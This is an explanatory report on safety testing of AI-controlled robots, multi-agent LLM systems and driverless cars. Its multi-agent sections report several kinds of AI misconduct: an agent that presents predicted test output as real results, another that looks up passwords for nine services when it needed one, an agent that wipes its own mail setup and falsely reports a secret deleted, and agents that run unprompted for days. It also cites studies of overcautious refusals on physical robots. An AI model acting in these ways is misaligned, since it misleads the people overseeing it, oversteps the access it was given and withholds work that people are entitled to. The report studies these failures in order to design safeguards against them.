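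ER 2's low image rate is also a problem. Utomo reports that the streaming version accepts at most one image per second, so someone walking towards the robot could be 2.5 metres away in one image and 0.9 metres away in the next. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid near people, but they do not give the number of trials or the distance at which it stopped. Google DeepMind said that human detection in the 1.5 generation is not safety-rated, and these figures give no reason to treat ER 2 differently.

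A robot might fail to carry out a model's correct decision, for example by dropping a bottle of solvent that the model decided to move away from a stove. According to Utomo, Google DeepMind's humanoid successfully picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%.

### From answering questions to controlling a robot

Researchers have begun to compare models from several companies by letting them control robots. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents a toolkit for such tests and reports results for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most of their trials.

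Refusing most of the time is a weak standard for a robot, since a model that refused 15 times out of 20 would still have gone ahead five times. Four instructions also cannot represent everything people might ask for. The toolkit is mainly useful because it makes outside testing practical. Once a test was ready, evaluating another model took three to eight hours, so researchers could repeat it whenever a company released a new version.

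*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) found that a model can refuse hazardous instructions in conversation but follow them when controlling a robot. In the tests, GPT-6 Astra operated a small robot arm and was given instructions with commonly known hazards. At each step, the model received two camera images, the position of the arm's joints and the instruction, and chose whether to move, finish or give up. In a second condition, the software first asked the same model for its reasoning and a yes-or-no answer, and a "no" would stop the arm before it moved.

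If the model recognises a danger when asked but acts anyway, a high score on written questions may be a poor guide to how it behaves. The first two ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test a model's answers, so they could miss this problem. The experiment was small, with 15 hazardous decisions in each condition. Even a model that refused all 15 times might have a true refusal rate of only 80%. But the remedy, an extra question, is simple enough to try widely. Each scene also contained a safe alternative, so the researchers could check whether the question would block harmless requests.

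Extra checks can be inexpensive. *LEASH* (2026) added three checks to a robot's planning process, and they accounted for 0.66% of the cost of a run. The average time rose by 3.6% with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.1 Sol, too little to distinguish from chance variation.

*LEASH* also found that models can behave very differently in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks with a person present. On the physical robot, every model except Grok 4.7 declined both its tasks without moving the arm. The paper suggests that rules built into the models may make them too cautious around people. Each model had only one physical run per task, so more runs might show a different pattern, but such a large difference is a reason to doubt safety scores that come only from simulation.

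Tests need to count completed work, refusals and injuries separately, as *LEASH* does, because a robot can look safe by refusing to act. A care robot that refused to hand anyone a cup would never spill hot tea on them, but it would be useless. Caution does not reliably prevent harm either. On one group of simulated tasks with a person present, Gemini 4 Argon completed none of its 18 runs and still caused harm in one. On another group, it finished safely eight times, stopped safely before finishing seven times and caused harm three times.

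Most of these tests are also short, while a robot may work beside the same person all day. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) is a benchmark for models that direct a humanoid robot working with people. The model receives its safety rules only once, at the start. They include slowing down when a person comes near and stopping if the person gets too close or the camera disconnects. A separate monitor checks whether the robot complies.

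Structural controls can enforce rules that depend on measurements such as distance. A rule such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" is much harder to enforce with a program, which would have to identify the blade and recognise a handover. That rule still depends on the model, and the robot could cut someone if the model fails to follow it.

### Recovery, human override and records

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether people can keep control of a robot when conditions change or something fails. Such control matters because refusing a bad instruction does not help once a robot has dropped something or entered the wrong area. The benchmark covers seven properties, including whether the robot uses only permitted abilities and whether it still follows its rules after an update.

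A recovery test introduces a failure and records what the robot does next. Suppose a warehouse robot loses its grip on a box. It might try again, ask another robot for help or call a person. The benchmark would count recovery attempts that are unsafe or break another rule, such as reaching into a packer's workspace to retrieve the box. It would also record whether the robot dealt with the problem locally when it could and called for help when it should have. A test that measures only task success might give full marks to a robot that retrieved the box in a dangerous way.

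To assess human override, testers mainly measure how long the system takes to show that it needs a decision, how long a person takes to intervene, and how long the robot takes to act on the intervention. They also check whether the system requests review in the right situations and whether the person can tell how to take over.

The audit test checks whether the robot's records are complete enough to reconstruct what happened. They should show who requested an action, which robot carried it out, which rules the system checked and whether anyone overrode it. If a robot entered a closed aisle, for example, an investigator could use the records to tell whether a manager had authorised it or the software had never checked.

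Qin and colleagues propose testing an update by measuring how often a chain of robot abilities still works afterwards, and how often the company has to go back to the previous version. This test would suit a company that replaces ER 1.6 with ER 2. A model that is safer on average may still interpret one of the company's instructions differently, or call a tool in a way that an older part of the system was not designed for.

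The benchmark belongs to a series of papers in which Qin and colleagues also propose their own software architecture for controlling robots. They designed the benchmark to work with other systems too, but its categories reflect their view that a robot's software should be divided into separate abilities that a company can permit, block or replace. A robot that runs on one large model might be hard to test this way.

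Override times also depend on who is tested. A researcher who is waiting for a robot to fail and has a hand on the controls will probably react faster than a packer who is carrying a box and has not had to stop the robot for months.

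## Tests of multi-agent systems: failures between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of language-model agents working in groups, built with seven frameworks (software kits for connecting agents), and sorted the failures into 14 modes. The modes fall into three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failure to check the result. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues list typical symptoms of failure. Agents misunderstand their roles, overwrite one another's information or get stuck in unproductive loops, often after weak delegation or ambiguous instructions.

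The 2025 catalogue explains why tasks fail, but a group of agents can also break a rule while completing its task. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had an AI auditor re-examine 100 records from the 2025 dataset, which reported 29 problems. In one record, an agent could not yet run a software test, so it passed along the output it predicted. The planning agent treated the prediction as a real result and declared the bug fixed. In another, an agent looked up the passwords for nine services when it needed access to only one.

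Records like these show what went wrong, but not what would have happened with a single agent, a different arrangement or an extra check. Newer studies deliberately vary the number of agents, their arrangement and the checks.

### More effective, less aligned

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared single agents with groups of agents running on the same model. Most of the team work at Anthropic, and the study mainly tested Anthropic's Claude models. The team designed 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

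In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modelled these tasks on American enforcement cases, including discriminatory lending and breaches of export controls. In the other two tasks, an AI software team wrote a program. One program recommended news articles, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

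Seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for its business value and for how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers scored the software tasks directly by running the programs and counting either views and false articles or costs and missed sepsis cases, depending on the task.

Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received the top ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also preferred those from single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

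The groups' higher business scores are less impressive than they seem, because graders were instructed to mark down any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. A group could therefore gain points for "effectiveness" just by doing what the client wanted, such as making more money from borrowers who keep extending their loans.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why the groups did worse on ethics, and proposed two explanations. The first is that dividing a job also divides responsibility for it. An agent that prepares only the financial projections has no reason to consider whether the whole plan is legal. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most suspicious articles first. False articles made up 88% of that group's top 50, compared with 20%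 for the single agent.

The second explanation is that objections did not spread. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored these concerns and then left them out of later emails. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own work. These explanations are plausible but less certain than the gap, because they rest on the researchers' reading of transcripts.

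Reorganising the consultancy made little difference. The team tried 90 versions, with 3 to 16 agents and several kinds of hierarchy, and the gap did not depend strongly on the structure. Changing the model mattered much more. The table shows how far groups fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
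| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and groups nearly disappeared in two settings. In the news task, both became more careful by the same amount, so the gap stayed. Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's. Two OpenAI models mostly had no gap, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. A company therefore can't assume that a group will behave either worse than a single agent or as well as one.

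### How an error spreads

A group can also go wrong with no conflict of goals, because one agent's mistake becomes another's starting point. Xie and colleagues model this in much the same way as epidemiologists model an infection. In each round, an agent may adopt a false claim from any agent whose messages it reads. If β is the chance that one such message succeeds, and k of those agents already repeat the claim, the chance that the agent adopts it is

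1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups in which agents broadcast to one another, β was 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from three others would therefore adopt it about 75% of the time. The chance that an agent later drops the claim, δ, was between 0 and 0.025 in every arrangement they fitted, so the agents almost never corrected themselves.

In the model, a small error grows if β × ρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the network of messages feeds back on itself. In a group of six agents that all read each other's messages, ρ is 5, so β × ρ is 1.85, far above δ. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is only a rough guide. In a one-way chain, for instance, ρ is zero, yet an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

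To test how errors spread in practice, the team put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions in each of six common frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and having some agents review the work did not reliably prevent this.

In groups run by a supervisor, an error that began with the supervisor reached the whole group in both frameworks tested. An error that began with a worker could spread only if the supervisor adopted it, so it reached 9.7% of the group in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

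Models are trained to follow their instructions, so the 100% spread of a false claim placed there is not typical of ordinary mistakes. When the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message instead, it reached the final output in less than 12% of runs in nearly every setting, but in 46.7% in one. It usually succeeded when they made the message look authoritative. Agents seem reasonably good at ignoring a stray false claim but bad at questioning one that appears to come from someone in charge.

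### Stopping the error between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that match the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for rewriting. The safeguard has three modes, which differ in how they treat uncertain claims. The fast mode labels them and lets them through, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents such as supervisors, and the strict mode checks them all.

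The team compared it with agents that review their own messages and with two existing guardrails, one that checks whole messages and one that checks which agent acts next. The averages were:

| Safeguard | Output free of the error | Output free of the error and usable | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check themselves | 32% | 32% | 92 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 150 |
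| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 218 |
| Whole-message guardrail | 79% | 11% | 99 |
| Next-agent guardrail | 76% | 16% | 65 |

The two existing guardrails kept most outputs free of the error, but largely by preventing the group from producing anything usable.

Claim checking did much better but used more tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The strict mode used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with about 13,000 when agents checked themselves. The fast mode used about 21,000 and did nearly as well as the strict mode on average, but it was less reliable in some conditions. In one framework, it kept only 58% of outputs clean when the false message looked authoritative.

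The safeguard also needs a blocking step. When the researchers removed that step but left the checks running, only 3.1% of outputs were clean, barely more than the 2.2% with no safeguard. A company that only logs suspicious messages should therefore expect little protection.

The test probably makes the safeguard look more effective than it would be in practice, for two reasons. The safeguard checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and many companies have no such well-organized record of what is true. Every run also contained a planted error, so the results do not show how often the safeguard would interrupt a group of agents that had made no mistake.

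### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a more open-ended test. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using six agents and trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. They had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own instructions. They ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Singapore's authorities advise against using for critical work, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the underlying model.

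The study describes eleven cases. In one, a researcher who did not own the agent and had no authority over it asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email. After the researcher kept pressing and approved a full reset, the agent wiped its own mail setup and falsely reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software.

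In another case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages and to add a follow-up question each time. The agents continued for at least nine days and began to design a system for coordinating agents. The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing, roughly what Xie and colleagues' strict mode uses for a single job, so the waste was small. The lack of a stopping condition was more serious, and one agent had also set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

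The researchers designed that test after a false alarm. They had thought two agents were stuck in an endless conversation, and the owner shut one down. It then turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Without a comparison, researchers can easily blame the agents for something a person caused.

The study has no control group, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is or what caused it. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. Finding out why the agent wiped its mail setup would require repeating the episode and changing one thing at a time, such as providing a deletion tool, using a different model or having a less insistent researcher. The episode also involved only one agent, so it provides little evidence about groups. But one example disproves a claim that something cannot happen, and a company planning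 to give an agent similar access should take it seriously.

### Checking actions before they happen

Singapore's guidelines recommend enforcing limits in the surrounding system instead of relying on the prompt. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this advice, although its tests used single agents. The benchmark's 580 scenarios cover customer service, email, calendars, finance, business intelligence and internal company knowledge. Each scenario contains a request, simulated tools and the correct sequence of tool calls. In 182 of them, a tool returns a problematic result, such as an error, incomplete data or misleading text.

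The best of six models got 74.8% right. The stronger models mostly failed by leaving out a necessary step, such as checking for conflicts before adding a meeting to a calendar. Long jobs were especially hard, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 82.3% on one-step jobs and 51.2% on seven-step jobs.

The researchers then compared two remedies. One added safety instructions to the agent's prompt. The other paused each tool call before it ran to check whether its details were valid, whether the agent had skipped a required tool and whether the call was redundant. If a call failed a check, the agent received an explanation and could retry twice. If both retries failed, the software blocked the call and alerted a person.

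The checks improved scores more than the instructions did for all six models. The checks raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while the instructions changed them by anywhere from −0.3 to +5.5 points and hardly helped the two strongest models at all. For Opus 4.5, the checks corrected 30 of the 151 runs that had failed and broke 2 of the 429 that had succeeded. They disrupted little legitimate work, but 123 of the 580 scenarios still went wrong.

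These checks are only partly structural. The software can hold back a tool call, but another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether the call is acceptable. The researchers used the same model to write the scenarios and judge the results. It may therefore have steered agents towards answers that it would later mark as correct, although its marks agreed with human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Seven of the eight researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents and stands to gain from demand for such checks.

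### Rules that no single agent breaks

Checking agents' actions one at a time can miss violations of a rule that applies to the whole group. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published tests of this problem in five simulated office jobs, with ten models from seven companies. In the first job, several service agents could each pay compensation to a customer, up to a limit. The total could exceed the company's cap even if every payment was within the paying agent's limit.

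The researchers then repaired each job. An AI auditor traced where the rule had failed, a second agent changed the software and a third reviewed the change. The table gives the failure rates before the repairs and in 20 new runs after them.

| Job | Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating customers | Combined payments exceed the cap | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Reviewing an incident | Reviewer accepts a powerful colleague's false account of the cause | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
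| Handling a discount request | Final email misstates whether anyone has approved or submitted the discount | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| Answering a request for records | Restricted information reaches someone who may not see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Reviewing a contract | Job goes to a reviewer without the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

The difference between the columns does not exactly measure the effect of the repairs, because the "before" figures combine ten models and the "after" figures come from a single setup. Even so, failures fell to zero in four of the five jobs.

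The successful repairs added the missing rule to the software at the point where one agent passed work to another. In the records job, an agent with access to confidential files answered requests relayed by another agent. It could have asked what the original requester was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. After the repair, each relayed request included the original requester's permissions. In the incident job, the repaired system independently checked the evidence before anything entered the official record.

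In the incident job, reviewers also deferred to authority, as people often do. They wrongly agreed in 1.7% of runs when an intern blamed an outside supplier, but in 20% when a vice-president with power over them made the same claim. They also looked at less of the evidence when the claim came from the vice-president. A follow-up with 48 runs suggests that the power mattered more than the job title, but it was too small to settle the question.

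The repairs did not obviously prevent useful work, but the evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. The repaired system completed all 20 incident reports and answered all 20 requests for records. In the contract job, it correctly referred all 20 contracts to a person, but all 20 were defective, so a system that referred every contract, sound or not, would have scored the same. Similarly, the reported result for compensation is that every total stayed under the $40 cap, which would also be true if the agents had refused to pay anybody.

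Fixing one rule also left other problems. New audits of the 100 repaired runs produced 30 further findings. Ma and colleagues classed 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and 2 as unproven leads. A company that repaired only the failure it had noticed might be overconfident about the rest of its system.

### Early warning

Ma and colleagues' auditor reads the record after the work is over, when an agent may already have sent an email or made a payment. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to flag errors while the work is under way. After each step, the model reads the record so far and either lets the work continue or identifies which agent made a decisive error and at which step. An error is decisive if correcting it could have saved the task.

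To teach the model where that boundary lies, the researchers used pairs of records that differed by a single step. One record stopped just before the error, when the right answer was to continue, and the other included the error. They then rewarded the model for identifying the exact step where the error occurred and the agent responsible.

False alarms are the main drawback of such a system because each one interrupts a run that is going well. The trained model raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs and found the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, found the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of successful ones. Over 1,000 otherwise successful runs a day, the trained model would interrupt about 24 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 432, so many that staff would soon stop reading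 the alarms.

The 2.4% figure may be too optimistic for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or steps that strayed from the goal, but real agents often make mistakes and recover. The model was also much less accurate on general tasks, such as researching a question online, than on mathematics and programming. It looks for errors that make a task fail, so it has no basis for flagging a group of agents that successfully completes a harmful task.

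### Do laboratory failure rates carry over?

Most of these experiments measure how often agents fail when given the opportunity. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, for example, a simulated customer went from one service agent to the next in search of more money, and the agents broke the cap 78% of the time. If only 1% of a real company's customers did this, and the agents broke the cap at the same rate, they would break it for about 0.8% of all customers. Likewise, few real consultancy projects are as ethically loaded as those that Shen and colleagues took from enforcement cases. The percentages are useful for comparing systems and safeguards, but a company can't use them to predict its own failure rate without knowing how often such situations arise.

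Narrower permissions would prevent some of the failures. An agent that cannot run commands on its computer cannot wipe its mail setup, so *Agents of Chaos* is better evidence about OpenClaw with unlimited access than about a well-restricted office assistant. But in the compensation job, the agents broke the cap without exceeding their individual limits. Halving those limits would only increase the number of payments needed to reach the cap, so the company would still need a limit on the total.

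Stronger models reduce some of these failures but not others. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings but did not change in the third. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Terra broke the compensation cap in a third of its runs, far less often than average, but disclosed restricted information in two-thirds of them. No model was the safest in all five jobs. These comparisons do not include GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which researchers have tested on robots and which may well do better. Either way, IMDA's advice to review a system again after changing its model makes sense for whole groups of agents as well as for single agents.

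Real use could also be harder than the tests. Most of Naik and colleagues' scenarios take one to three steps, and accuracy fell steeply as tasks became longer.

None of these experiments involved robots, and safeguards that suit office work may be too slow for robots. Xie and colleagues' fast mode took about a minute longer per usable result than letting agents check their own work. A warehouse could accept that delay while its agents planned routes, but a robot that has just detected a worker in its path has to brake within a fraction of a second.

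## Deployed systems: safety records and incident investigations

Records of deployed systems show harm that happened in ordinary use, which laboratory tests do not. Ten injuries a year would be alarming in a fleet of five robots but remarkably few in a fleet of a million, so counts of harm need to be divided by a measure of use, such as miles driven or hours worked.

A reliable injury rate measures how often people get hurt. Finding out why requires investigating particular incidents to establish what the machine sensed, what its software did and which safeguard should have stopped it. Driverless cars have the best public evidence on both questions, largely because American regulators require their operators to report crashes.

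### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That works out at about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

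For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. The rates for all injury crashes were:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
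| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar across cities, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The overall reduction therefore depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Excluding San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73%.

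The reduction also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, but 88 rear-end crashes, only 48% fewer than expected. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it is less able to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

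### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

No public record lists every crash by human drivers, so Waymo estimates their crash rate. It starts with the crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, and divides their number by the miles people drove there. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It then makes two main adjustments.

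The first adjustment is for location. Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, where taxis also do much of their business. Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by the share of its own mileage driven there, so that its cars' driving on busy streets is not compared with human driving in quiet suburbs.

The second adjustment is for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the adjustment divides the police-reported figure by 0.68. This raises the human rate by nearly half, and an overestimate of unreported crashes would make Waymo's cars look safer by comparison than they are. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer.

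Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. This is the right choice because Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so they have to be compared with individual drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by total human mileage would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

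Chance does not plausibly explain the result. Random variation might move a count of 182 by about 26 in either direction, which would put the reduction between roughly 80% and 85%. The benchmark is less certain. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Underreporting may also differ between cities.

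The human benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when driverless cars replace its current traffic, but less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver. Waymo says no public data exist from which to calculate a benchmark for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

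### What independent researchers have found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate.

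This supports Waymo's main conclusion but not its exact figure. The two studies cover different years and count different kinds of crashes, since a crash can be serious enough for a police report without injuring anyone. The Austin result is probably not as bad as it looks, because the study ended before Waymo opened its service there to the public in March 2025 and so probably included few miles in that city. Waymo's later and larger record in Austin shows 84% fewer injury crashes. Still, the early result is a reason not to assume that a good average applies to every new city from the first day.

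Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and check the calculations. On Waymo's website, David Zuby, the IIHS's chief research officer, welcomes this openness and expects it to foster independent research and public trust. Crash data can't test his prediction about public trust.

According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Deaths are especially hard to assess. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND study *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's fleet has only recently driven about that far. Its category for the worst crashes combines deaths with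 serious injuries, and three crashes are too few to analyse separately.

### What an average can hide

Cars in a driverless fleet can all make the same mistake because they run the same software, whereas human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent. AI agents built on the same model can also share flaws. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software misjudged which way the pickup would go. Waymo corrected the software and later issued a recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update.

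The crash rate is a poor warning of such faults. It averages over several years and many versions of the software, so a new fault would have to cause many crashes before the total visibly changed. It also counts crashed vehicles, not people, so a Waymo car that drove into a road crew and injured ten workers would add one crash to the 182.

The crash rate does not count dangerous behaviour that ends without a collision. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. These incidents put children at risk but did not add to the crash rate. Austin's school district reported that the cars kept passing stopped buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

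### Injury data on robots

No maker or operator of industrial robots publishes anything comparable to Waymo's data, and public records are sparse. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots through a keyword search of a national register of workplace deaths. Most of the victims were struck by a robot that was fixed in place but moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

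The main American source on robot injuries is the severe-injury reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, typically amputating fingers or fracturing the head or torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking people's legs and feet. This pattern suggests that stationary and mobile robots need different safeguards.

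The 77 accidents cannot be used to calculate a reliable accident rate. Employers have to send OSHA these reports only when a worker is admitted to hospital or loses an eye or a body part, so a cracked rib treated without admission would not appear. The federal reports also don't cover the many states that run their own schemes, and a keyword search misses any report in which the employer wrote "machine" instead of "robot". Industry bodies count how many robots factories have installed, but nobody publishes how many hours people spend within reach of them, so a robot that works all year behind a locked fence counts the same as one that hands parts to a worker.

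There is no public data series on injuries involving humanoid robots. Companies' own reports of accident-free work are weak evidence at this stage, partly because the fleets are small. If 100 humanoids each worked 2,000 hours without injuring anyone, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 15 injuries per million robot hours. For comparison, American private employers record roughly 12 injuries and illnesses per million hours of work from all causes.

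Agility Robotics keeps every Digit humanoid it has deployed behind physical barriers, so a clean safety record would mainly be evidence that the barriers work. It would provide little evidence about the safety of a humanoid that shares a corridor with people.

Disputes occasionally reveal more information. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull. Figure denied this and said it had fired him for poor performance. The lawsuit shows that companies may hold relevant test results, but a contested allegation about a robot's strength does not measure how often robots hurt people.

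### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had driven more than five million driverless miles by the autumn of 2023. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

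Two investigations that Cruise commissioned, by the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explain much of what went wrong. The software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is a sensible response. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as a person's.

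The safeguard that caused the worst of the harm worked as designed, but it relied on a false description of the scene. A rule to stay put after any collision with an unidentified object would probably have prevented the dragging, though stopped vehicles would sometimes block lanes. A safety filter that calculates correctly from an out-of-date map has the same weakness.

Cruise then failed to disclose the crash fully. The day after it, Cruise staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but that nobody at these meetings stated it outright. The staff meant to rely on a video to show it, and connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's written report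 to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

This was a problem of safety as well as honesty, because the rest of the fleet ran the same software and stayed on the road for about three weeks while regulators lacked the most important fact about the crash. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision.

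Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. A month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

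The case is strong evidence about one fault and one company's conduct, because investigators had the car's data and the employees' messages. It cannot establish whether Cruise's cars injured more people per mile than human drivers did, but it does illustrate why a good mileage record is not enough to show that a fleet is safe. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven five million miles, so it would more likely than not have had no such crash, even with the fault in every car.

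### Waymo's cars in a construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) places the closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and describes a second incident that month, in which a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Neither incident involved a collision or injuries.

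Two safeguards failed in the construction closure. The cars should have recognised the closure and stayed out, and the process for correcting their software should have prevented another such incident. In May, Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The DMV noted that the three cars entered the closure "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents. Even if a company tests a correction against every situation it has recorded, the correction can fail when the cars meet a new arrangement of cones, signs and lorries.

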